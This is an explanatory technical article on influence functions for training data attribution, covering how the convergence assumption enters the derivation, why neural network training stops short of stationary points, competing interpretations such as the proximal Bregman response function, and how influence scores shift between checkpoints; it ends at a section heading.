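# Checkpoint choice and non-convergence in influence estimates for neural networks

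## What does an influence function compute, and where does it assume convergence?

Training data attribution is the study of how individual training examples shape a machine-learning model's behaviour. One of its main tools is the influence function, a formula that estimates how a trained model would change if one training example were given slightly more or less weight. Researchers use it to look for mislabelled data, trace a prediction back to the examples behind it, and study what large models learn from their training text. The formula uses only derivatives at one set of model parameters, so it takes far less computation than retraining the model.

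Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in robust statistics in 1974, and in 1977 Dennis Cook studied which single observation most affects a fitted regression line. This was a practical concern because one outlier can shift a least-squares fit arbitrarily far, as Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*. Koh and Liang (2017) brought the method to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They note that a typical experiment in the older literature had 24 data points and 10 parameters. At that size a statistician can solve for the best fit exactly, and so can safely assume that the fit is finished, but this assumption starts to matter with neural networks.

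### The basic terms

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector $\theta$. For a training example $z$, the loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the network does on that example. Classifiers and language models mostly use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. The training loss is the average over all $n$ examples:

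$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla R(\theta)$ lists the slope of this loss with respect to each parameter. Training starts from random parameters and repeatedly takes a small step downhill, $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t g_t$. The learning rate $\eta_t$ scales the step, and $g_t$ is usually the gradient on a small random batch of examples (a minibatch), because using all $n$ examples at every step would take too much computation. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one step. A converged, or stationary, point is a set of parameters where the gradient of the full training loss is zero.

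The Hessian $H=\nabla^2R(\theta)$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It describes curvature, which is how fast the slopes change as the parameters change. The query $q$ is the test example or behaviour whose dependence on the training data we want to know.

### The derivation

Give one training example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and suppose that training finds the best parameters for the new objective. The optimum is then a function of $\epsilon$:

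$$\hat\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\; R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$$

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) calls this the response function. At $\epsilon=0$ it gives the original model, $\hat\theta$. At $\epsilon=-1/n$ the weight of $z$ cancels, which is equivalent to deleting $z$ from the data. Finding $\hat\theta(-1/n)$ exactly would require retraining, so the influence function instead computes the slope of the response function at $\epsilon=0$.

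A smooth function has zero gradient at its minimum, so for every small $\epsilon$

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta(\epsilon))=0$$

Convergence enters at this line. At $\epsilon=0$ the line reads $\nabla R(\hat\theta)=0$, and everything below depends on it. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\epsilon$ gives

$$\left(\nabla^2R+\epsilon\nabla^2L\right)\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta(\epsilon))=0$$

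Setting $\epsilon=0$ and solving for the parameter change:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The extra weight on $z$ pulls the parameters down the slope of $z$'s own loss, and the inverse Hessian turns that pull into a movement, long in directions where the training loss is flat and short where it is steep. The chain rule then carries the movement over to the query's loss:

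$$\frac{dL(q,\hat\theta(\epsilon))}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=-\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

This number is the influence score of $z$ on $q$. A negative score means that more weight on $z$ would lower the query's loss. Multiplying the score by $-1/n$ gives the predicted change in the query's loss from deleting $z$. Some works, including *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), drop the minus sign from the score because they measure the effect of removal instead of added weight.

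A one-parameter model shows the size of the approximation error. With training examples 1, 2, 3 and 6 and loss $\frac12(\theta-z)^2$, the best $\theta$ is the mean, 3, and the Hessian is 1. For $z=6$ the slope is $\theta-z=-3$, so the formula predicts that deleting the 6 changes $\theta$ by $-0.75$. The actual change is $-1$, because the mean drops to 2. The prediction falls short because the formula treats the deleted example's weight as infinitesimal, when it is a quarter of the data. With a thousand examples, it would fall short by only a tenth of a percent. The formula can be evaluated at any checkpoint, but its prediction depends on the checkpoint. If training had stopped early, at $\theta=1$, the slope would be $-5$ and the predicted change $-1.25$.

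Koh and Liang's own derivation makes the missing piece easier to see. They expand the zero-gradient condition around $\hat\theta$ and solve for the parameter change $\Delta_\epsilon$, which gives

$$\Delta_\epsilon\approx-\left(H+\epsilon\nabla^2L\right)^{-1}\left(\nabla R(\hat\theta)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\right)$$

and only then strike out $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$, on the grounds that $\hat\theta$ is a minimum. If it is not a minimum, a term $-H^{-1}\nabla R$ stays behind. That term does not shrink with $\epsilon$. In a dataset of 55,000 examples the effect of one deletion carries a factor of 1/55,000, so even a small leftover gradient can mean a parameter change much larger than the one under study. What the score still means in that case is a question of its own.

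The derivation requires three conditions besides a zero gradient. The optimum must be unique, because otherwise $\hat\theta(\epsilon)$ could refer to more than one set of parameters. Koh and Liang ensure this by assuming that the training loss is strictly convex (shaped like a single bowl). The Hessian must be invertible, and *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) points out that deep networks violate this condition because their loss surfaces have completely flat directions. The usual fix is damping, which adds a positive constant to the Hessian's diagonal so that it can be inverted stably. The loss must also be twice differentiable. These conditions can fail separately. For example, a network can have a gradient of exactly zero and still have a singular Hessian.

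### Why training stops short of a stationary point

The most obvious reason to stop training before convergence is the cost of compute. Developers of large language models usually fix the length of a run in advance, based on a compute budget. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes the standard recipe as about 20 training tokens (word pieces) per parameter, a ratio that isn't based on where the gradient reaches zero. Even tiny networks can take impractically long to converge. Koh and Liang trained an image classifier with only 2,616 parameters for 500,000 steps, and it had not converged. Another 500,000 steps, each on the full training set, lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12.

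Developers sometimes stop training early because a model that keeps training on the same data begins to memorise it and does worse on new data. Bae and colleagues saw their small language model overfit after a few passes through its training text, so they trained it for only ten passes.

Longer training often does not bring the gradient to zero. The best evidence comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*. They trained ResNet-101, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection with the usual schedule, which cuts the learning rate tenfold every 30 passes through the data. Within each stage the training loss levelled off, but the norm (length) of the gradient, estimated over the full training set, stayed roughly constant. The norm did not go to zero at constant learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 either, and smaller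 rates gave larger gradients. Extending one run from 90 passes to 300 did not help. A language model, Transformer-XL, behaved the same way. On the smaller image dataset CIFAR-10, however, the gradient could reach zero, so the finding concerns large tasks that the model does not fit perfectly.

Parameters can keep moving because of minibatch noise or because the learning rate is too high. At an exact minimum, the gradients of all the examples average to zero, but those in one minibatch do not, so the next step at a non-zero learning rate moves the parameters off the minimum. A high learning rate can keep them moving even without this noise. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary gradient descent on a smooth function of two variables for which theory guarantees convergence at learning rates below 0.02. The parameters settled at a learning rate of 0.01, but at 0.04 they kept jumping among a few points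 indefinitely. The loss averaged over time still looked stable, so a flat loss curve is weak evidence of convergence.

Reports from language-model training also give no sign that gradients approach zero. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that for most optimizers, gradient norms tend to grow over a run when the learning rate follows the common cosine or linear schedules. In a 120-million-parameter run in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025), the norm more than doubled towards the end. The paper attributes this to an interaction between weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters), normalization layers and the learning-rate schedule. These figures probably overstate the full gradient, because training logs usually record minibatch gradients, which contain noise. The updates to the parameters can still shrink. In *OPEN-1B*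 (2026), a language-model run of 80,957 steps, the relative size of the updates to some attention weights came to depend essentially on the learning rate times the weight decay, and fell as the schedule lowered the learning rate. Parameters may therefore barely move at the end of such a run only because the learning rate is tiny.

Cross-entropy loss adds another difficulty, because it may have no minimum at finite parameter values. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) studies the case where a linear classifier can get every training label right. Scaling up the parameters of a classifier that does so makes every correct answer more confident and lowers the loss further, so the loss approaches zero only as the parameters grow to infinity. The simplest example has one parameter $w$ and loss $\log(1+e^{-w})$. Its slope, $-1/(1+e^{w})$, is negative at every finite $w$.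 At $w=10$ the slope is only about $-0.000045$, which looks like convergence, but the curvature has also fallen to about $0.000045$. The slope divided by the curvature is the leftover term $H^{-1}\nabla R$ from the derivation, and it stays near $-1$ however long training runs. A small gradient therefore doesn't guarantee that the neglected term is small. A penalty on the size of the parameters restores a finite minimum, and Koh and Liang used one for their logistic regression. The problem is probably milder for language models, because their training text allows many continuations of the same words, which keeps the loss well above zero.

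### How researchers check the scores

The most direct test is leave-one-out retraining, which involves deleting $z$, training again, and measuring how the query's loss changes. Koh and Liang did this for a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, and for the 500 examples with the largest predicted effects, the predicted and measured changes matched closely. For their small neural network, they instead continued from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps without the example. Bae and colleagues call this warm-start retraining, and they call training again from scratch cold-start retraining. Both reach the same parameters when the optimum is unique, but they may not in neural networks, so a reported match with "retraining" means little unless we know which procedure was used.

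Leave-one-out retraining needs a new run for every example, and the effect it measures is small. Changing the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the minibatches, can easily alter a query's loss by more than removing one example among many thousands does. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests influence scores on larger changes to the data. The tester draws many random subsets of the training set, each containing the same fraction of it, trains a model on each subset, and measures the model's output on the query. The sum of the influence scores of the examples in a subset serves as the prediction for that output. The LDS is the Spearman correlation (the Pearson correlation of the ranks) between the predictions and the measured outputs, averaged over queries. An LDS of 1 means that the scores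 put the subsets in the right order for every query, and random scores would give an LDS of about 0.

The cost is still considerable. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets, trained on each with several seeds, and averaged over up to 2,000 queries. The seeds matter more than one might think. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that noise from retraining pulls the measured score towards zero. For Pearson correlation the relation is

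$$\rho_{\text{measured}}=\frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

where $R$ here stands for the number of seeds per subset and $\lambda$ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. Their median estimate of $\lambda$ is 3.43 for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, and 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. With the common choice of five seeds, a flawless method would then measure about 0.77 on the first task and 0.96 on the second. An LDS of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 is a better result than it looks, and comparing raw values across tasks is risky. Vary and colleagues also count the choice of checkpoint among the sources of randomness in the scores themselves.

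The LDS uses only ranks, so a method whose scores are all ten times too large gets the same LDS as one whose scores are correct. This matters when comparing checkpoints, because gradients and curvature both change in scale during training. Two checkpoints can have the same LDS even when they give very different estimates of how much a given example matters.

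## What does the score mean when training stopped early?

Suppose a researcher takes a checkpoint from the middle of a run, deletes one example from the training set and continues training. The query's loss changes, but much of that change may have nothing to do with the deleted example, because the model was still learning and its parameters would have kept changing on the full dataset too.

Suppose we stop training the one-parameter model from the previous section, with examples 1, 2, 3 and 6, at $\theta=1$. If we then delete the 6 and train to convergence, $\theta$ rises to 2, a change of $+1$. The influence function at $\theta=1$ predicts $-1.25$, which has the opposite sign. The signs differ because the measured change includes the effect of longer training. Training to convergence on all four examples would have raised $\theta$ to 3, a change of $+2$, and deleting the 6 lowers that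 end point by 1.

Bae and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a partly trained classifier that separates points in a plane. When they remove one point in a corner, the influence function bends the class boundary near that point, while retraining from the checkpoint changes the whole boundary to fit the other points better.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) says the formula's meaning is "not obvious away from an optimum". Since 2017, researchers have offered several interpretations that leave the formula mostly unchanged but differ on what it estimates.

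### A Newton step with a shared term

A Newton step is a single jump to the point where a quadratic approximation of the loss has zero gradient. The expression for $\Delta_\epsilon$ in the previous section, before Koh and Liang strike out the leftover gradient, is exactly such a step. Write $\tilde\theta$ for the parameters at which training stopped, $g=\nabla R(\tilde\theta)$ for the leftover gradient, and $N_{\epsilon,z}$ for the Newton step from $\tilde\theta$ when example $z$ has extra weight $\epsilon$. In an appendix on non-convergence, Koh and Liang keep $g$ but drop the terms in $\epsilon g$ and $\epsilon^2$, which leaves

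$$N_{\epsilon,z}\approx-H^{-1}g+\epsilon\left(-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\tilde\theta)\right)$$

The bracket holds the usual influence on the parameters. The term $-H^{-1}g$ is the movement that the leftover gradient would cause anyway, and it is the same whichever example gets the extra weight. (The appendix's opening sentence leaves out the factor $\epsilon$, so the equation is the statement to rely on.)

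Multiplying by the query's gradient turns this into a change in the query's loss, and the term $-H^{-1}g$ becomes a constant for that query. Adding the same constant to every training example's effect doesn't change the differences between examples, their order, or a Pearson correlation across them. However, the sign of a measured change no longer shows whether an example helps or harms. The constant also differs between queries, so pooling measured changes from several queries can hide a good match between them and the scores.

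The approximation holds only near a local minimum, as Koh and Liang state. One of the terms they drop is $\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla^2L(z,\tilde\theta)H^{-1}g$, which is proportional to $\epsilon$, like the influence term, and depends on the curvature of $z$'s own loss. It is negligible only if the leftover gradient $g$ is small, but in the one-parameter model $g=-2$. The formula predicts that deleting 1, 2, 3 or 6 changes $\theta$ by $0$, $-0.25$, $-0.5$ or $-1.25$. Putting the dropped term back adds $0.5$ to each, giving $+0.5$, $+0.25$, $0$ and $-0.75$, which match the formula's predictions at the converged point. The ranking stays the same here because all four examples have the same curvature. In a neural network they do not, so the leftover gradient can also change the ranking when training stops far from a minimum.

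Koh and Liang's test fits this interpretation. The Hessian of their unconverged image classifier was not positive definite (the loss did not curve upwards in some directions), so they added damping of 0.01. They took the 100 examples with the largest predicted influence and continued training without each one in turn. The predicted and measured changes in loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86. This was a fairly easy test, though. The effects of the most influential examples are the easiest to distinguish from training noise, and the network was probably already close to a minimum, since much longer training barely lowered its loss.

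### A nearby point with the same gradient

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, remove the requirement to be near a minimum. The usual derivation keeps the gradient at zero while the weight on $z$ changes. Their Theorem 1 keeps it at whatever value it had when training stopped:

$$\nabla R(\Theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\Theta(\epsilon))=\nabla R(\tilde\theta)$$

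Here $\Theta(\epsilon)$ is the new set of parameters, with $\Theta(0)=\tilde\theta$. The right-hand side does not depend on $\epsilon$, so its derivative is zero, and differentiating both sides at $\epsilon=0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\Theta}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}+\nabla L(z,\tilde\theta)=0$$

Solving this yields the usual $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\tilde\theta)$, which here is an exact derivative however large the leftover gradient is. The implicit function theorem requires a continuously differentiable gradient and an invertible Hessian, but not a convex loss. It guarantees that, for small enough $\epsilon$, exactly one such point exists near $\tilde\theta$.

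In the one-parameter model the slope at $\theta=1$ is $-2$. With the 6's weight removed, the slope is $-2$ at $\theta=-0.67$, so the same-gradient point moves by $-1.67$. The formula's $-1.25$ is the linear approximation to that move. The score is also the ordinary influence function for a tilted loss, which is the training loss minus the linear term $g^\top\theta$. This tilted loss has zero gradient at $\tilde\theta$.

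The weakness is that training is not designed to reach a point with a particular non-zero gradient. If $\tilde\theta$ is stationary, the theorem's point has a natural meaning because it is a stationary point of the reweighted loss. Schioppa and colleagues warn that even then retraining is not guaranteed to reach that point, and they show that two runs with slightly different weights can drift far apart.

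Negative curvature is another difficulty. The theorem allows the Hessian to have negative eigenvalues, but in the corresponding directions, where the loss curves downwards, the inverse Hessian reverses the gradient's sign. Extra weight on $z$ then moves the same-gradient point up the slope of $z$'s loss, while gradient descent would move the parameters down it. This can easily happen in practice. In Schioppa and colleagues' ResNet experiments, the most negative eigenvalue was about $-5$, far larger in magnitude than their regularization of around $10^{-4}$. Where eigenvalues are exactly zero, Schioppa and colleagues hold the parameters fixed in those directions and apply the theorem to the rest.

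### A loss that the stopped model already minimises

Bae and colleagues replace the training loss with one for which the stopped parameters are already optimal. Let $f(\theta,x_i)$ be the network's output on training input $x_i$, and let $\ell_i(y)$ be the loss on that example when the output is $y$. Their objective, written here for added weight, is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\tilde\theta,x_i)\big)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\tilde\theta\|^2$$

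where

$$D_i(y,\tilde y)=\ell_i(y)-\ell_i(\tilde y)-\nabla\ell_i(\tilde y)^\top(y-\tilde y)$$

The quantity $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, the height of the loss above its tangent at the old output. It is zero when the output has not changed, and it is never negative if the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are. The last term penalises distance from $\tilde\theta$, and $\lambda$ is the damping. At $\epsilon=0$ the stopped parameters therefore minimise the whole objective, however early training stopped. For squared error and cross-entropy, the divergence has the same effect as replacing every training label with the stopped model's own prediction.

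Bae and colleagues call the minimiser, as a function of $\epsilon$, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). At $\epsilon=-1/n$, which corresponds to deleting $z$, the PBRF describes a model that does worse on $z$ but otherwise keeps its predictions and parameters close to what they were.

This construction also deals with the negative curvature. Bae and colleagues subtract the tangent in the space of outputs, whereas the tilted loss above subtracts a line in the space of parameters. The output version cancels the part of the Hessian that comes from the network's own curvature, which is the part that can be negative. What remains at $\tilde\theta$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix

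$$G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i^\top\,\nabla^2\ell_i\,J_i$$

where $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, and damping makes it invertible. Many implementations already used $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$ as a convenient stand-in for the inverse Hessian. As *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out, for the PBRF it is no stand-in but gives the exact derivative. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* adopted this interpretation for models of up to 52 billion parameters, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, already describes it as a classical approach.

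### The non-convergence gap

The PBRF can be used to measure how much the unfinished training matters. Two copies of the model start from $\tilde\theta$ and train with one example's weight removed. One minimizes the original loss plus the damping penalty, and the other minimizes the Bregman objective plus the same penalty. Bae and colleagues define the non-convergence gap as the difference between the parameters the two copies reach. Only the copy trained on the original loss can still learn from the rest of the data. In the one-parameter model without damping, that copy ends at $2$ and the other at $-0.67$. If they start from the converged value of $3$ instead, both end at $2$ and the gap is zero.

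Bae and colleagues split the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining from scratch into five components: the non-convergence gap, the choice between warm and cold starts, damping, treating the response as linear, and errors in computing the inverse. They measured each component as the average distance between two models' outputs on the training set. For each experiment, they trained a base network for some number of epochs (passes through the training data) and chose 20 training examples at random. They deleted these one at a time, each time training from the checkpoint for half the original number of epochs.

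Bae and colleagues found that non-convergence was the largest component, at 61.7, for a small language model, a two-layer Transformer trained on the Penn Treebank text collection for ten epochs. The warm-start gap was 57.9, the damping gap was 30.8, and the remaining two components were 5.0 and 3.3. The difference between the two largest components is smaller than the uncertainty on the warm-start figure, which is 5.1. Results for image classifiers varied. On handwritten digits, non-convergence was the largest component for the network VGG13 (8.6, against a warm-start gap of 7.4) but was only 0.1 for AlexNet, where the warm-start gap was 13.4. For logistic regression, which they trained to convergence, all five components were zero to three decimal places.

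The gap shrank as Bae and colleagues lengthened the base run of a small digit classifier from 100 to 9,000 epochs. They suggest this happened because the gradient approached zero. That is plausible for a few thousand images that the network can fit almost perfectly, but it may not carry over to large tasks such as ImageNet, where the gradient norm stayed level in the runs by Zhang and colleagues. The gap also depends on the length of the follow-up, because a longer one gives the copy trained on the original loss more time to learn. The Transformer's 61.7 is the result of five more epochs of training on a model already prone to overfitting, so it is not a fixed property of the checkpoint.

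Bae and colleagues also compared influence estimates with measured changes in test loss on the digits. For a network with two hidden layers, the Pearson correlation was 0.98 with the PBRF, 0.22 with warm-start retraining and $-0.55$ with cold-start retraining. For ResNet-20, a deeper image classifier, the corresponding correlations were 0.81, 0.02 and 0.09. With only 20 deletions, chance often produces correlations of 0.2 in either direction. The PBRF correlations are much too strong to be chance, but most of the retraining correlations are compatible with no relationship.

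These low correlations are puzzling if longer training only adds the same constant to every example's effect, because a constant cannot lower a correlation for a single query. An appendix by Bae and colleagues helps explain them. They ran two follow-up runs, one with the full data and one without the example, and added the difference between the resulting parameters to $\tilde\theta$, which removes the effect of longer training. On the digits, the correlation with influence estimates rose from 0.21 for ordinary warm-start retraining to 0.73. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, it rose from 0.05 to 0.69.

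Longer training therefore explains much of the mismatch. In a real network its effect is probably not constant, because moving the parameters changes the gradients of both the query and the training examples. Differences between queries could also contribute, if the correlations pool several of them. The PBRF still matched better, at 0.98 and 0.91, so longer training doesn't explain all of the mismatch. Damping is one likely cause of the rest, since ordinary retraining has no penalty on distance.

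### Does the formula still estimate the effect of removal?

One objection is that this saves the formula by changing the question it answers. Someone who computes an influence score usually wants to know what the model would have been like without the example, not what a model with the same leftover gradient or the same predictions would be like. Bae and colleagues accept that the question has changed, which is why they call non-convergence a "gap" rather than an error. They argue that the effect of longer training is a nuisance nobody wanted to measure, so where it causes the mismatch, the influence function is arguably more useful than retraining. They add that common uses do not depend on exact retraining.

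The one-parameter model shows how much the possible targets differ. For the last row, suppose the original run started at $\theta=0$ and covered a third of the distance to its optimum.

| Target | Change in $\theta$ from deleting 2 | Change in $\theta$ from deleting 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function at $\theta=1$ | $-0.25$ | $-1.25$ |
| Same-gradient point, or PBRF without damping | $-0.33$ | $-1.67$ |
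| Delete, then train on to convergence | $+2.33$ | $+1.00$ |
| Delete and train on, minus the effect of training on with all the data | $+0.33$ | $-1.00$ |
| Train again from $\theta=0$ without the example, for the same number of steps | $+0.11$ | $-0.33$ |

The nuisance argument is right about the third row, where the $+1$ isn't useful to someone studying the 6 because it mostly reflects how unfinished the model was. But removing the nuisance gives the fourth row, where the formula still has the wrong sign for the 2. In the last row, which is closest to what people usually mean by "without this example", it also overstates the effect of the 6 almost fourfold. The formula does rank the two examples correctly in every row.

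The formula measures how strongly an example pulls on the model at the checkpoint and leaves out the example's earlier effects. The training example 1 gets a score of zero because the model at $\theta=1$ fits it perfectly, yet retraining without it would have raised $\theta$ by 0.22. The PBRF has the same limitation because it keeps the model close to its current predictions, which the deleted example helped to shape. It is therefore closer to making a model unlearn an example than to training the model without it.

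The target in the last row is well defined even without convergence. *Iterative Approximate Cross-Validation* (2023) estimates the leave-one-out parameters at every step of gradient descent by following the updates, and proves that under mild conditions the estimates are accurate even far from convergence. For neural networks, the unrolled derivative similarly tracks the effect of an example's weight through every training step. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) cites its independence from convergence as an advantage over influence functions. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) prove that under certain assumptions influence functions approximate the unrolled derivative after long enough training, even when the loss is not convex. Their result supports using influence functions late in a run,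 but not at an early checkpoint.

Some evidence supports the point about common uses. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of a set of digit images and ranked the images by self-influence, the score of an example on its own loss. The top 20% by the PBRF version of this score contained over 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions also did much better than checking at random. But random checking is a weak baseline, and self-influence tends to be high for any example with a large gradient, so ranking by it can reveal wrong labels even if the scores don't predict the effect of retraining. The result doesn't show that the sign or size of a score is right, and both matter when estimating how much a behaviour would weaken if a source were left out of the training data.

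*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* leaves open how well the PBRF captures the aspects of training that its researchers care about. They expect such local scores to miss large changes, such as the formation of complex circuits. *ZOIF* (2026), a method for choosing training data, computes the score at a pretrained checkpoint without further training and more modestly calls it a "local influence proxy". The score has its classical meaning only when the leftover gradient vanishes. ZOIF needs only the order of the scores, because it uses them to rank the candidate examples and pick the best.

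## How much do scores change between checkpoints?

Influence scores generally change from one checkpoint to another. Sometimes only their scale changes and the examples keep their order. In other cases the order changes too, and an example that lowers the query's loss at one checkpoint raises it at another.

### The checkpoint and the training step

An influence score computed at one checkpoint doesn't depend on when training used the example. Suppose a run uses a document at step 1,000 and an identical copy at step 90,000. The two copies have the same gradient at any one checkpoint, so they get the same score. Their effects on the final model may still differ, because the model was in a different state at each step and had more training left after the first.

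Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, isolate the effect of the training step. They estimate how the final model's loss would change if an example were deleted from the one minibatch that contained it, with every other minibatch left in place. They applied this to the language model Pythia-410M, trained on 1% of the Pile text collection. The average effect was high very briefly at the start, low for much longer, and then rose gradually. Choosing better batches only during the opening period, less than 4% of the run, gave about half the benefit of choosing them throughout. These effects all refer to the same final model, so they show that the order of the data matters, but not how much scores differ between checkpoints.

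*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), which introduced the TracIn method, uses the dot product of two examples' gradients at a checkpoint to approximate the effect that training on one of them at that checkpoint would have on the other. Scores from many checkpoints can therefore indicate when an example would help most, even if training used it at a different step or never used it. They don't show the effect the example actually had, which also depends on whether it caused large updates earlier in the run, as *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) points out.

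### Why scores change

The simplest reason scores change between checkpoints is that gradients shrink as the model fits its examples. In the one-parameter classifier from the first section, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-w})$ and the model gives the correct class probability $p=1/(1+e^{-w})$. The loss has slope $-(1-p)$ and curvature $p(1-p)$. If a training example and the query both have this loss, their gradient dot product is $(1-p)^2$. The table leaves out the minus sign of the influence score.

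| $p$ | Dot product | Curvature | Dot product divided by curvature | The same, with damping of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.667 | 0.471 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.111 | 0.053 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0101 | 0.0009 |

As $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.99, the dot product falls 1,600-fold. The curvature falls too, so dividing by it reduces the drop to about 66-fold. Damping undoes much of that correction, and the score in the last column falls about 520-fold. Once the curvature is well below 0.1, the damping makes up most of the denominator, so the score changes roughly in proportion to the dot product.

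The ranking of training examples can change between checkpoints because the network learns some examples faster than others, so their gradients shrink by different factors. Suppose the correct-class probability rises from 0.6 to 0.99 for one training example and from 0.7 to 0.8 for another. The slope of the loss with respect to the network's output shrinks from 0.4 to 0.01 for the first example but only from 0.3 to 0.2 for the second, so the second will probably rank higher at the later checkpoint.

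Gradient size can also jump at a single checkpoint. *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2024), a study of image-generating models, reports that some examples have unusually large gradients at particular checkpoints and then appear influential for many different queries. Rescaling the gradients reduces this problem. The study also reports that scores can be noisy if they use very early checkpoints, where gradients fluctuate, or checkpoints near convergence, which offer little information.

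Changes in curvature can reorder examples even if no gradient changes. Suppose a model has two parameters, the query's gradient is $(1,1)$ and a training example's gradient is $(1,-0.5)$. With a curvature of 1 in both directions, the influence score is $-(1-0.5)=-0.5$, so the example helps the query. If the curvature in the first direction rises to 10, the score becomes $-(0.1-0.5)=+0.4$, so the example harms the query.

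The third reason is that the model learns different features at different stages, which changes the direction of the gradients as well as their size. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies this in the most detail.

### The Bayesian influence function

Lee and colleagues measure influence with the Bayesian influence function, which replaces the single set of parameters in the classical formula with a probability distribution over parameters. Give each training example a weight $\beta_i$, and let

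$$p_\beta(\theta)\propto\varphi(\theta)\exp\Big(-\sum_i\beta_iL(z_i,\theta)\Big)$$

where $\varphi$ is a prior distribution. Parameters with a lower weighted loss are more probable. Now differentiate the query's expected loss with respect to $\beta_i$. The exponential contributes $-\mathbb E[L(z_i,\theta)L(q,\theta)]$, and the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one contributes $+\mathbb E[L(z_i,\theta)]\,\mathbb E[L(q,\theta)]$. Together they give

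$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\beta_i}\mathbb E[L(q,\theta)]=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(L(z_i,\theta),L(q,\theta)\big)$$

The influence of an example is therefore the negative covariance between its loss and the query's loss. If parameters that give low loss on the example also tend to give low loss on the query, the covariance is positive, the score is negative, and extra weight on the example lowers the query's expected loss. The derivation does not require a zero gradient or an invertible Hessian. For models with a unique optimum and an invertible Hessian, the result approaches the classical influence function as the dataset grows.

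To study one checkpoint $\theta_t$, Lee and colleagues add a penalty $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta_t\|^2$, which acts as damping. They start at the checkpoint, take many small gradient steps with random noise added, record the losses along the way, and compute their covariances.

The one-parameter model with examples 1, 2, 3 and 6 illustrates the penalty's effect when the checkpoint is at $\theta=1$, the prior is flat, and $\theta$ itself is the quantity of interest. With $\gamma=0$, the distribution centres on 3, and the score predicts that deleting the 6 changes $\theta$ by $-0.75$. This is the classical prediction at the converged point, so the checkpoint has no effect. With $\gamma=4$, the centre is 2 and the prediction is $-0.5$. As $\gamma$ grows, the centre approaches 1 and the score approaches the heavily damped classical score at the checkpoint. The Bayesian score is therefore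 defined at any checkpoint, but it describes a neighbourhood that extends less far towards the optimum as $\gamma$ grows.

The definition also covers examples that training has not yet reached. For these, Lee and colleagues take the same derivative at a weight of 0 instead of 1, which measures the effect of introducing the example.

They predict when scores should change using singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models whose optimum is not unique. The theory describes learning as a series of abrupt moves between regions of parameter space. Suppose that during such a move the distribution has probability $\pi$ in the new region and $1-\pi$ in the old one. The covariance is then the average covariance within the regions plus

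$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_q$$

where $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_q$ are the differences in the expected loss of the training example and the query between the two regions. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.25 halfway through the move but only about 0.01 when $\pi=0.99$, so this part of the score can spike during a transition and then almost vanish. It has one sign if the move improves both losses and the other if it improves one at the expense of the other. The theory thus predicts both peaks and sign changes. But an optimizer follows a single path through parameter space and does not maintain a distribution, and Lee and colleagues name the link between the two as their main theoretical gap. The case for changing influence therefore rests mostly on experiments.

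### How a dog first helps and later harms a sparrow

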